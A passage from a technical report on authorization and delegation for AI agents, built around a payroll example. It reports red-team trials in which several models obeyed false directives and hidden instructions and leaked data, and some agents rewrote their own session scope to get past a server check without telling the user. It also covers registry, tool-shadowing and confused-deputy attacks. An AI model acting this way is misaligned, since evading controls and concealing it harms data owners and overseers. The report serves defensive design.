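With the prompt rule, there were no leaks in 33 trials. Only the 18 trials with Claude Opus 5 show that the rule helped, because that model leaked in all 18 trials without it. The other 15 were with GPT-5.6, which had declined every pretext even without the rule. Nobody tested the rule on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini. Still, the change in Claude Opus 5 is very large, and a company that can't yet alter its tools has good reason to add such a rule.

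### False system directives

A false system directive is closer to what Dana does when she claims to be payroll-admin, because in both cases the sender wants the model to accept authority that the sender lacks. These trials can measure a model's resistance only when the tool has a validated identifier and no prompt rule, so that a model that complies gets the data. The next table gives the leaks under those conditions. The confidence intervals combine false directives with hidden instructions.

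| Model | False directive | Hidden instruction | 95% interval for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0% to 13% |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 11% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 34% to 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 59% to 86% |
| Qwen3 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 9% to 91% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0% to 66% |

GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed every false directive, and some agents cited the directive as their authorization. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 obeyed none. For false directives alone, the same statistical method gives an interval for the rate of obedience of 82% to 100% for each of the two models that obeyed, 0% to 23% for Claude Opus 5, and 0% to 20% for GPT-5.6. These differences are too large to be chance. However, the intervals apply only to the researchers' wording, and a user like Dana would try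 others.

Models that resisted one kind of attack did not always resist another. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed every false directive in the user's message but none of the instructions hidden in the data. Claude Opus 5 refused all the false directives but complied every time the request came with a business pretext. A company that tested Claude only with false directives would have wrongly concluded that its agent was safe.

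The small models add almost no evidence here. Llama 3.2 resisted both attacks, but in one of the two trials it made no tool call, so it may have failed to follow the instruction.

Baig and colleagues describe how their impression changed as they added models. The results for Claude alone suggested that models resist the attacks well. Those for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested the opposite, but GPT-5.6 then resisted them well. Size may explain part of the difference between the two OpenAI models, since GPT-5.4 mini was a smaller version. Whatever the cause, a company can change its exposure to these attacks by switching models, without changing its code.

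### What happened when the identifier was gone

With the identifier removed, the server accepted no call that named another hotel. In the 56 pretext trials, 24 agents visibly tried to reach one, including all 13 that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true number may be higher, because agents connected through MCP had no field for a hotel number, so the server often had no attempt to log.

Even so, 12 of the 56 trials leaked. The test system stored the record of which hotel the session covered in a place where the agent could edit it. In those 12 trials, 11 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one on GPT-5.4 mini, the agent changed its own scope and then used the tool normally. The server read the altered scope and returned the other hotel's data. None of the 12 agents told the user what it had done.

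The request made under the business pretext was only for another hotel's figures. When the tool did not return those figures, the agents found their own way around the restriction. Several Claude agents also considered changing the scope but decided against it, and one described the idea as "circumventing the control rather than working within it".

An agent needs write access to rewrite its scope, but access alone doesn't make it do so. Every agent that rewrote its scope could run commands outside the tool, so Baig and colleagues first thought this extra access explained the difference. But when they ran Claude Opus 5 with and without it, keeping everything else the same, the model leaked in 0 of 15 trials either way.

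Claude's restraint would not stop Dana, because she controls the client and can rewrite anything stored there herself. If the payroll client keeps her team number in a file and the server trusts that file, she can still claim another team by editing it, even if the tool no longer has a team argument. The server must take the scope from something she cannot alter, such as a credential signed by the login service. The hotel company's real system does this, according to Baig and colleagues, but the test system did not.

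The server's log also caused problems. The researchers' first detection method found only five of the 12 rewrites. They found the rest by checking the scope in force at each call, which the log also recorded. In other trials, an agent used a session that belonged to a different trial, and the log attributed its calls to the trial named in the session. So one Claude agent that had leaked nothing appeared at first to have obeyed an injected instruction. A log that copies the caller's name from the credential presented will record an impostor's actions under the victim's name, as the ServiceNow platform did.

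### Two kinds of zero

No leaks occurred in 33 trials with the prompt rule, and the tool without an identifier accepted no request for another hotel in 56 trials, but the two results support different conclusions.

The zero leak rate measured with the prompt rule is an estimate of how models behave. With 33 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. A rule that failed once in every 100 requests would produce 33 clean trials about 72% of the time. If we count only the 18 Claude trials, the only ones where the rule demonstrably changed anything, the upper limit rises to about 18%. More clean trials would lower these limits, but a new model or a cleverer request could raise the leak rate again.

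The tool's result of zero follows from its definition. It had no argument for a hotel, and the server refused any call that included one. This refusal is essential because Dana can write her own client and ignore the published list of arguments. Short of a programming error, the server wouldn't accept such a call even if the trial were repeated a million times.

But this zero covers only one route to the data, and the 12 leaks came by another. To find every such route, developers have to check not only the tool's arguments but also what the client can write, what other tools it can call and where the server gets its session information. When leaks of any kind are counted, the tool without an identifier did worse than the prompt rule, with 12 in 56 against none in 33. That comparison is unfair to the tool, because the models that rewrote their scope were never tested with the prompt rule.

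Baig and colleagues also report no leaks in 108 trials that combined a false directive or hidden instruction with one of the other two versions of the tool, and they take this as evidence that the interface withstands such attacks. The trials show little about the interface, however, because they all used Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, which had refused the same attacks when the identifier was available. The case for the interface rests on the missing identifier argument and on the pretext trials, in which agents did try to get past it.

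Three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that runs the hotel system, so they were testing their own design. They report many results that count against it, including the 12 leaks and an early conclusion about access that their controlled test overturned. They offer their research data and sample code only on request, which makes independent checking harder. The control is the weakest part of the experiment because only three trials, all with Claude, used an ordinary task. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much useful work an agent loses under each version.

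Zhao and colleagues measured how moving the choice to the server affected task completion in their retail test. They replaced the faulty lookup with one that asked for the customer's street and checked it on the server before revealing any account. Agents then completed 66.5% of tasks, against 66.0% when only one customer had that name, so the change did not measurably reduce completion there. Agents also made no changes to the wrong account, which the design guarantees when the customer is truthful and knows the street. Zhao and colleagues warn, however, that the lookup answers anyone who knows the street. Since a street is easy to find out, the lookup prevents mistakes about honest customers but would not keep out an impostor.

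### Who fills in the field instead

Developers of agent frameworks have known about this problem for some time. *How to pass run time values to tools*, a guide for the popular framework LangChain, warns that letting the model control a user ID "may lead to a security risk". It recommends that the application's code, never the model, supply the ID.

This stops the model from choosing the ID, but it doesn't stop Dana if the application's code runs on her side of the boundary. She could replace that code and send the administrator's ID herself. The ID wouldn't have come from a model, but the server would still have no proof that she was entitled to use it.

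Google's *AuthServices*, the documentation for a server that connects agents to databases, describes a safer arrangement called authenticated parameters. The client sends a signed token from a login service, and the server replaces the argument in the tool call with a value from that token. If Dana's client named another employee, the server would replace that name with hers.

A user ID suits this method because each login has exactly one. A team number is harder because Dana has three teams and her token can't show which one she means to review today, so someone still has to choose. If the company leaves that choice to the model, the agent can reach the records of all 30 of her employees during a task that needs only 10.

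## Agent registries and who may change them

The company's orchestrator may pass Dana's request to another agent before the request reaches the payroll server, using the address listed for that agent in the registry. If Dana can change that address, the orchestrator sends the task and any accompanying credential to her own program.

Suppose each entry in the company's registry holds an agent's name, address, public key, description and owner. The registry then has five operations, and the server needs a separate check for each.

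| Operation | Who should be able to perform it | What Dana gains without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Register a new entry | Any logged-in employee, under an unused name; only administrators for names such as "payroll-admin" | An agent of hers that looks official |
| Update an entry | Its owner; only administrators may change the owner | Tasks meant for someone else's agent |
| Look up an entry | Anyone who needs to contact the agent, and only the public fields | Other agents' credentials, if the registry stores them |
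| Approve a pending entry | Someone with the right to grant everything the entry asks for | Permissions that nobody entitled to grant them has granted |
| Revoke an entry | Its owner or an administrator | The power to remove a genuine agent and perhaps take its name |

Revocation can also fail to take effect immediately, because orchestrators often cache registry entries to save time. An agent that an administrator has removed may keep receiving tasks until the cached copies expire.

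Even with these checks, a lookup can lead to errors. The entry may be false, as when Dana registers an agent under her own account and describes it as the company's approved payroll tool. Or the entry may be true but resolve to the wrong agent, because two agents share a name or someone has altered the orchestrator's copy. The orchestrator may also treat a stated role as a permission. An entry may accurately describe an agent's job as "payroll administration", but whether the agent may change salaries depends on what an administrator has granted it. If the software reads the permission from the description, anyone who can edit the description can grant permissions.

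### A registry open to everyone

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and its database served as a registry by linking each agent's name to an owner and a credential. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found in January 2026 that anyone on the internet could read and change the whole database without logging in. The site's public code contained a database key, which is normal for this type of database if the developer also sets rules for which rows each caller may read or change, but Moltbook had no such rules.

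The database held about 1.5 million authentication tokens. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent, because the platform would have accepted the token as valid. If the registry had stored only public keys, the leak would have mattered much less, since a public key lets others check an agent's signatures but not produce them.

Moltbook's maintainer blocked read access to the sensitive tables less than two hours after Wiz made contact. Public tables were still open to changes, and Wiz was able to edit a live post. The maintainer closed this gap 75 minutes after the first fix. Write access was arguably the more serious problem, because thousands of agents read the posts and an attacker could have put instructions for them in the text.

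Registration had hardly any limits either. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each, and the platform had no way to check whether an "agent" was a program or a person. If an orchestrator on such a platform chose agents by popularity, one person could easily manipulate its choices by supplying all the votes.

Wiz has a commercial interest in such findings, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same misconfiguration independently. Wiz doesn't report any malicious use.

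### Approving more than one holds

OpenClaw, the framework that ran Ash, has an approval step for new devices. A device asks to connect and lists the permissions it wants, which OpenClaw calls scopes, and an operator approves the request. Let *R* be the set of scopes requested and *A* the set that the approver holds. A simple safe rule is to allow the approval only if

*R* ⊆ *A*

so that nobody can approve more than they have themselves.

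Versions before 2026.3.22 didn't make this comparison. An operator allowed to pair devices could approve one for broader scopes than the operator held, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. An operator who also controlled the device would then have gained those scopes. The fix, described in Averlon's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq*, passes the caller's scopes to the approval function and rejects any request that exceeds them.

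But operators could also approve devices with a chat command, which didn't pass on the caller's scopes. OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) records that an operator without administrator rights could use this command to approve a device for administrator access. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.3.28. According to the summary reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-hc5h-pmr3-3497*, the command path "reopened device pairing escalation". An approval function that rejected requests without the caller's scopes would have blocked this route too.

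The same kind of mistake appeared elsewhere in the pairing code. OSV's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026) describes the missing comparison in the approval of nodes, the connected machines through which an agent can act. OSV's *CVE-2026-42426* describes a later flaw, fixed in version 2026.4.8, where node approval accepted a general write permission instead of the narrower pairing permission. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) reported that chat users other than the owner could issue the codes that start a pairing. Exploiting that flaw required an account already allowed to send the agent commands, which Dana has.

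These five flaws were all in one small part of one program. Each fix closed the reported route but left others open, which illustrates why complete mediation is hard to achieve by fixing flaws as they are reported.

A company may want an IT officer to approve the payroll agent's access without being able to read salaries, but the rule *R* ⊆ *A* forbids this. The company can instead record the right to grant a permission separately from the right to use it. The server then has to check that the approver has the right to grant every scope in *R*.

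### An agent administrator who could take over other programs

Microsoft Entra ID, a service that companies use to manage logins, can now give AI agents their own identities. Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role to manage these identities. The role was documented as covering only agent-related objects, but Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) reports that its actual scope was broader.

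A person with the role could become the owner of accounts unrelated to agents. These accounts, called service principals, belong to programs such as backup jobs and security tools. An owner can add a new credential to a service principal, sign in with it, and gain all of the program's permissions. Silverfort demonstrated this by using a test account with only this role to take over a service principal with Global Administrator rights, which are among the most powerful in the system.

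The likely cause, according to Silverfort, is that Microsoft had built agent identities on top of ordinary service principals, so the role's permission to change an agent's owner applied to service principals in general. If so, the server checked that the caller was an Agent ID Administrator but not that the object was an agent.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out a fix by 9 April. An attacker already needed to have the role, and few organisations had assigned it. But Entra's interface didn't mark the role as privileged, so an administrator could have assigned it without much thought, for instance to managers like Dana who wanted to register agents for their teams. In Silverfort's customer data, about 99% of organisations had at least one privileged service principal that someone with the role could have taken over, though Silverfort sells identity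 security and its customers may not be typical.

### Shadowed names and poisoned registries

An attacker can redirect a lookup without changing the genuine entry. In MCP, the program that runs the agent, called the host, often connects to several tool servers at once, and two of them can advertise tools with the same name. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes tool-name shadowing, in which a malicious server registers a tool name that a legitimate server already uses, and the host silently sends calls to the malicious server. If Dana's server offers a tool with the same name as the company's salary tool, a call may go to Dana's server even though the model chose the correct name.

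Registry poisoning directly changes the host's stored list of tools. According to Metere, attackers can do this through prompt injection or an unvetted discovery service. He reports that adversarial tests of unprotected systems produced both problems, but he gives no rates.

A host can avoid simple name collisions by identifying each tool by its server as well as its name, but it then needs a reliable way to identify the server. An encrypted web connection shows that the host has reached the address it asked for, but Metere points out that an attacker can get a valid certificate for his own address. The connection doesn't show whether the organisation has accepted that server as a supplier of tools.

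### Attested admission, step by step

Metere's proposal adds this decision without changing any MCP message. The server's operator publishes a short signed document at a fixed address on the server. It names the server and its publisher and states a clearance, meaning the most sensitive class of data that the server may handle. Before using the server, the host fetches the document and makes these checks in order, refusing at the first failure:

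1. The document is well formed and declares that it describes an MCP server.
2. It carries a signature and names the signing key.
3. The key is in the trust root, the host's own list of accepted keys.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root permits this key to vouch for the clearance claimed.
6. The signature matches the contents.
7. The clearance is at least as high as the task requires.
8. If the document lists the addresses for which it is valid, the server's address is among them.

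The fifth check enforces the host's decision about which clearances a publisher may assert with each key, so a company with a valid key for ordinary internal data can't declare its own server fit for medical records. The eighth check stops an attacker from copying a genuine document to another server. In the strict version of the software, the host also locks the trust root at start-up, so nothing that happens during a session can add a key.

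The operator of the host lists the permitted tools for each server, and the host checks every requested tool name against this list before it sends anything. If an admitted server later advertises an unlisted tool for deleting mailboxes, the agent can't use it, whatever text is in the model's context.

Metere's adversarial tests included 31 altered tool names and 12 invalid documents. The host refused them all and accepted the valid cases. He also had a small language model, Llama 3.2, generate attacks, and the host refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 distinct forged documents. These large numbers add little to the argument, because an exact comparison refuses every name that isn't on the list and the model had no signing key. They mainly test the code for errors. The smaller set of tests was more informative because it showed that an earlier version accepted genuine documents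 from the wrong address, and Metere then added the eighth check.

Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the software, and most of his tests used simulated servers. In a live test with Google's Gmail server, the host allowed a listed tool and blocked an unlisted one. But Google publishes no clearance document, so this tested the list of tools and not the eight checks. Metere reasons that the design prevents shadowing because an unadmitted server never receives a call. This reasoning doesn't cover two admitted servers with the same tool name, and neither do any of the adversarial tests he summarises.

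The design also has no way to withdraw a single document before its signing key expires, and it doesn't detect when an admitted server changes what a tool does. An open version of the software only warns about failed checks.

How well this protects against Dana depends on who runs the host. Metere assumes that the host and its trust root are sound and that threats come from outside, so a user who runs her own host can remove the checks. If the company runs the host, Dana can't make the agent call an unlisted tool. She may still be able to make it call a listed tool that she has no right to use, because the server has one list for all users.

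### Signed agent cards

Agents that call one another need similar information about each other. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for such calls, has each agent publish an agent card. According to specification.website, the required fields include the agent's name, a description, the addresses where it accepts calls, and its skills. Listing a skill describes something the agent can do but doesn't give it permission to do it.

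The documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, calls the card "the client's only source of truth about a remote agent". Someone who alters a card can therefore redirect calls to another address, remove the login requirement or advertise skills the agent lacks.

Version 1.0 of A2A lets publishers sign their cards. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the publisher puts the card into a standard form, with fixed order and spacing, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes. The publisher then signs those bytes and attaches a reference to the public key. The recipient rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature. AG2 points out that the signature stays with the card when a registry stores it or passes it on, whereas an encrypted connection protects the card only in transit. A registry operator who changed the address in a signed card would invalidate the signature.

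This protection has two gaps. The first is that signing is optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post from a gateway software vendor, summarises the rule: publishers may sign cards, and clients should verify signatures when present. A client that also accepts unsigned cards gains very little from verifying signatures, because an attacker who can alter a card can also delete its signature.

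The other gap is in which keys the recipient trusts. The signature includes an address where the recipient can fetch the public key. If the recipient trusts any such address, Dana can write a card for a "payroll-admin" agent, sign it with her own key, point to that key and pass the check. The company has to decide in advance whose keys it accepts and what happens when it withdraws one, and the same post notes that these decisions fall to the operator.

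If the verifier has a suitable list of keys, a valid signature proves that a known publisher approved exactly these contents. It doesn't show whether the description is true, whether the agent is allowed to do what the card advertises, or which model answers at the listed address. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, make the last point about agent identifiers in general, because an owner can register a valid identifier and later swap the model behind it.

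### Client registration in MCP

MCP also needs a registry of clients. When a user connects an agent to a protected tool server, an authorization server logs the user in and issues a token to the client program. The authorization server has to identify that program, at least to show the user its name and send the result to the right place.

The November 2025 edition of the Model Context Protocol (2025) allowed dynamic registration, in which a program registers itself with the authorization server and receives an identifier without any action by the user. Any program can therefore add an entry under a name of its choice. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed the method that edition recommended instead, in which the client's identifier is a web address where the developer publishes a description of the client. According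 to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, the July 2026 edition was current in September and deprecates dynamic registration. Developers can also register a client by hand in advance.

The July edition of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the authorization server to verify that the identifier inside the published description matches the web address exactly. The server must also check that the description is well formed and contains the required fields, and that the return address in the login request, where the server will send the result, is one the description lists.

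The match shows that whoever controls the web address published the description. An attacker trying to pose as a well-known client can't publish a false description at that client's address, and the rule on return addresses keeps the login result from going to a website the attacker chooses. This is an improvement over a name that any program can give itself.

The client identifier doesn't show which program sent the request. It is public, so Dana's own program can send the official client's identifier. If the official client runs on users' computers and receives the login result there, Dana's program can receive it there too. The server would then record her program's request as coming from the official client.

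This matters only if the payroll server relies on the official client to limit what Dana can request, because the token is still hers whichever program she uses.

### When a label decides who gets the work

Even if the registry is accurate and every card has a valid signature, an orchestrator still has to choose an agent, and it may choose by reputation. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring what happens when a displayed identity influences this choice.

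In each task, an orchestrator directs four subagents to complete a job. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so every change goes through a subagent it has authorized. One subagent has a hidden harmful goal, and the other three serve the user. In the threat model, an attacker can alter one subagent's instructions or displayed identity, but not the permissions or the software.

Mao and colleagues either hid the subagent's identity or displayed it, truthfully or falsely. The identity information was the subagent's model, its tier (a frontier model or a cheaper one), or whether it belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. They combined seven such identity conditions with three harmful goals, three rules on how many subagents to consult and 30 scenarios, which gave 1,890 tasks. They ran these tasks on 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software and obtained 27,826 valid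 runs. The table gives results for the harmful subagent across eight orchestrators in OpenCode, one of the three agent programs.

| Displayed identity | Result for the harmful subagent | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | It received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Model family | Its response governed what was carried out | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model name | It received part of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
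| Tier | The orchestrator called it first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Tier | It carried out the action | 14.6% | 18.5% |

False labels gave the harmful subagent more authority on each of these measures. False tier labels had little effect on whether it received work, and the direction of that effect varied between orchestrators. When the subagents came from different families, the one from the orchestrator's own family received about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even split.

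These differences in the averages may reflect the subagents' models as well as their labels. The benchmark can change a subagent's label without changing its model, but in the examples that Mao and colleagues print, the group of subagents changes too. In one pair, the run with true labels used cheaper models from four families, and the run with false labels used four copies of a single cheap model. The finding that orchestrators favour their own family doesn't depend on comparing true labels with false ones.

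When another subagent contradicted the harmful advice, orchestrators still acted on that advice in 72% of cases on average, with a range from 48% to 100% across the 16 combinations. Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs in which authority persisted after a contradiction, fewer than 3% of the total. A language model scored the runs, and its agreement with human experts on 96 runs was good but not perfect.

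In a further test with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, Mao and colleagues added proof that each displayed identity was real, but this did not help. The end-of-task harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode and from 20.6 to 23.4 in Pi, and barely changed in OpenClaw. They think this is because proof makes a label more persuasive without making the subagent safer. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, although the end-of-task harm score still rose slightly in two of the three programs.

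Signed cards could have the same effect in the payroll company. The orchestrator may give an agent access to salaries because a signature proves who published it, even though the publisher's identity has no bearing on whether the agent needs that access. The company can let the orchestrator use cards to find agents and keep permissions in a separate record that only administrators can change. When an agent calls the payroll server, the server authenticates it and looks up its permissions in that record. Those permissions cover what the agent may do on its own account, but the server also has to determine whether the agent is acting for Dana.

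## Delegation between agents and the confused deputy

When an agent acts for Dana, the payroll server deals with two principals, Dana and the agent's service account, and only the service account can change salaries. Security engineers encountered this kind of mismatch in permissions long before language models existed. Their best-known example involves a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form a computer can run.

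### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX, where users could run it.
2. The compiler collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
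3. To make this possible, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
4. The same directory held the company's billing information, in a file called BILL.
5. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file.
6. The compiler passed this name to the operating system and requested permission to write to the file.
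7. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Every check worked as its designers intended. The user was allowed to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. But nothing checked whether the user was allowed to write to BILL. According to Hardy, the request would have failed if the compiler had been able to make it on the user's authority alone.

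Hardy finds no rule that the compiler could have used to check the file name. Rejecting files in other directories would stop people from sending output where they wanted it. The compiler's programmers couldn't have rejected names in SYSX, because that directory didn't exist when they wrote the code, and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Rejecting only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. The debugging code was correct until engineers gave the compiler its licence for an unrelated purpose, so a review of that code when it was new would have found nothing wrong.

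The compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, but it could not specify which one a request relied on. It supplied only a file name, and the operating system allowed the request if either source permitted it. Security engineers now use the term ambient authority for permissions that apply automatically to every request a program makes, without being specified in the request.

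### Losing the user along the way

Like the compiler, the payroll agent has ambient authority, which it gets through its service account. The compiler copied the user's file name exactly, but a stochastic deputy may also pick a wrong name on its own.

An agent can misuse such authority even when nobody asks it to. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent tried to change the permission directly instead of filing a request.

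With several agents, the server has even less information about who wants the action. Suppose Dana uses a reporting agent that can't change salaries but can send work to the payroll agent. She asks the reporting agent to have a salary raised.

| Call | Identity that the recipient verifies | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dana to reporting agent | Dana | Nobody |
| Reporting agent to payroll agent | The reporting agent | Dana |
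| Payroll agent to payroll server | The payroll agent's service account | Dana and the reporting agent |

All three recipients authenticate their caller correctly. The payroll server still receives a request from a principal allowed to change any salary, with no verified information about Dana. The reporting agent could add her name to its message, but that would be a claimed identity, which Dana's own text could have changed.

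Biometric Update points out that a permission granted through a shared administrator account looks legitimate afterwards, because the log names the service account, not the employee who wanted the change.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, rejects letting agents reuse a user's login. If a company did this to keep Dana's name attached to what its agents do, each agent would inherit all of her access, and nobody could tell its actions from hers. He also warns that forwarding a user's token from service to service gives thieves a new place to steal it at every hop.

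People share logins when the official way to delegate is slow. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives the example of Bob, who has permission to read Alice's file and wants Carol to read it too. Only Alice can change the list of permitted readers, so if she is away, Bob will probably give Carol his password.

### Escalation as anything the task doesn't need

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define escalation by the user's task. Let *q* be a user's request and *T*(*q*) the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An agent escalates if, at any point while handling *q*, it produces an action *τ* with

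*τ* ∉ *T*(*q*)

The actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with their arguments. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of *T*(*q*) in practice, so a defence has to approximate it.

This definition differs from the usual one, in which escalation means exceeding what an administrator has granted. If Dana's agent is reviewing one of her teams and also reads another of her teams' data, that is escalation according to Ji and colleagues, although the company permits her to read both. If Dana asks it to raise a salary, the raise fulfils her request, so it belongs to *T*(*q*) and isn't escalation if the definition is read literally. A user's wishes are a sensible standard when she is being deceived, so the definition suits that case much better than one in which she is hostile.

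Ji and colleagues derive five attack vectors from the kinds of message in their model:

- a malicious user's own request
- an instruction hidden in a tool's result
- an instruction planted in a document database that the agent searches
- a message from one agent to another, which they treat as the confused deputy attack
- a tool call by an unverified agent from a third party

Their main case study combines the last two. A homeowner installs a web browser application with its own search agent on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework where agents broadcast messages to one another. The home also has an agent that controls the door lock. The search agent has no access to the lock, but its hidden instructions make it broadcast a request to open the door whenever the homeowner runs a search. The lock agent receives the request and unlocks the door.

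Ji and colleagues got the same result with an honest search agent by planting an instruction in content it retrieved. They also demonstrated the attacks on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents message each other directly. They call the weakness pervasive, but their evidence is limited to demonstrations on three related frameworks, without success rates.

### Tracing the path to a tool

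Their defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules that individual programs cannot override. SEAgent builds a graph of each round of work, with an arrow for every flow of information between users, agents, tools and databases. Developers label each tool with attributes such as its sensitivity, and label each agent as trusted or unverified. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path that led to it against a list of forbidden patterns.

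One pattern forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, no matter how many trusted agents are in between. In the case study, SEAgent finds a path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool and blocks the call. Tracking the path restores some of the information lost when each service authenticates only its immediate caller.

It wouldn't stop Dana, though. If the company built both the reporting agent and the payroll agent, it would label both as trusted. Her request would match no forbidden pattern, and SEAgent allows anything that no rule forbids. The labels cover agents, tools and databases, but not what a particular user may do. Ji and colleagues deal with malicious users by keeping each user's history separate. This stops a guest's words from entering the owner's session but doesn't determine what the guest may do in their own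 session.

On AgentDojo, a public set of attacks that hide instructions in tool results, the attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. On an extended version of another benchmark, attacks through poisoned databases succeeded 50% to 80% of the time without a defence, depending on the kind of harm, and never against SEAgent. Both zero success rates depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. Ji and colleagues tested the confused deputy defence only on the lock example, and they ran no experiment on malicious users.

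How much SEAgent hinders ordinary work is harder to judge. Ji and colleagues used the API-Bank benchmark to measure correctness, the share of tool calls and arguments that matched a reference answer. The table gives the results with SEAgent's memory component switched on.

| Tools needed for the task | Undefended agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Two | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 66.7% | 77.8% |
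| All tasks | 73.0% | 68.3% |

Ji and colleagues call the overall difference modest, but the average includes a fall of 24 percentage points on tasks with two tools. The rise of 11 points on longer tasks has no obvious cause and may be noise from a small group of tasks. The memory component may explain part of the fall. In a rewritten version of the benchmark without that component, correctness on two-tool tasks dropped only from 79% to 71%, and SEAgent blocked none of those tasks by mistake.

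Ji and colleagues report that, in systems with several agents, SEAgent completed somewhat more tasks than the undefended version. But they ran this test without labels or enforcement, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would block legitimate cooperation between agents.

### The intersection rule

A rule that covers both Dana and the deceived homeowner has to take account of the user, the agent and the task. Let *U* be the set of actions that the user may perform, *A* the set that the agent may perform, and *T* the set that the current task needs. The server allows an action *x* only if

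*x* ∈ *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Thakker gives part of this rule in Help Net Security. When an agent does a task for one person, it should keep its own identity and also carry that person's, so that it can do only what both the agent and the person are allowed to do. The task further limits what the agent can do.

For Dana's salary review, *U* allows reading 30 records, *A* allows reading and changing all 1,000, and *T* allows reading the 10 records of one team. The intersection allows only reading those 10 records.

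| Action | Dana may | Agent may | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a salary in the team under review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read a salary in another of her teams | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read a salary in another manager's team | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change a salary in the team under review | No | Yes | No | Refused |

Each of the three sets prevents a different failure. *U* stops Dana from using the agent's authority. The homeowner and the lock agent may both open the front door, but *T* prevents that during a web search, which doesn't require an open door. *A* matters when the user has more permissions than the agent. If the payroll administrator asks the reporting agent for a chart, an instruction hidden in the data can't make that agent change salaries.

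*T* is the hardest set to determine because the task begins as a sentence in a chat. Biometric Update describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The workflow identifies the exact dashboard, checks that she may request it, and shows her what the agent will submit. When she confirms, it records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action. The receiving system accepts one submission that matches the record, and any other dashboard or access level needs a new confirmation.

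Dana can confirm a larger task than her real one, but no task description can add anything to *U*. A company that can't yet define tasks precisely can therefore stop her escalation with *U* and *A* alone, if the server can reliably identify both the user and the agent.

### A token with two names

Many services already use OAuth, a standard that lets a program reach a user's data with a token instead of the user's password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, extend it so that a service can trade the token it received for a new one to use further along the chain. Engineers usually call this standard RFC 8693. At the payroll company, it could work as follows:

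1. Dana signs in, and her client sends the resulting token to the payroll agent with her request.
2. The agent sends Dana's token to the authorization server as the subject token and its own as the actor token. It also names the payroll server as the target and lists the permissions it wants.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides, under the company's policy, whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can include a field that names the agents eligible to do so.
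4. The authorization server issues a new token, with Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor.
5. The payroll server validates the new token and looks up the permissions of both.

Jones and colleagues call this delegation and distinguish it from impersonation, in which the new token names only Dana. The payroll server then can't tell the agent from Dana, so it can't apply *A*. An agent that leaves out the actor token can obtain only an impersonation token.

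If the company signs its tokens, Dana can't replace her name with the administrator's. She might still gain another user's access if the agent keeps earlier users' tokens and picks the wrong one, so ordinary code should take the subject token from the current session.

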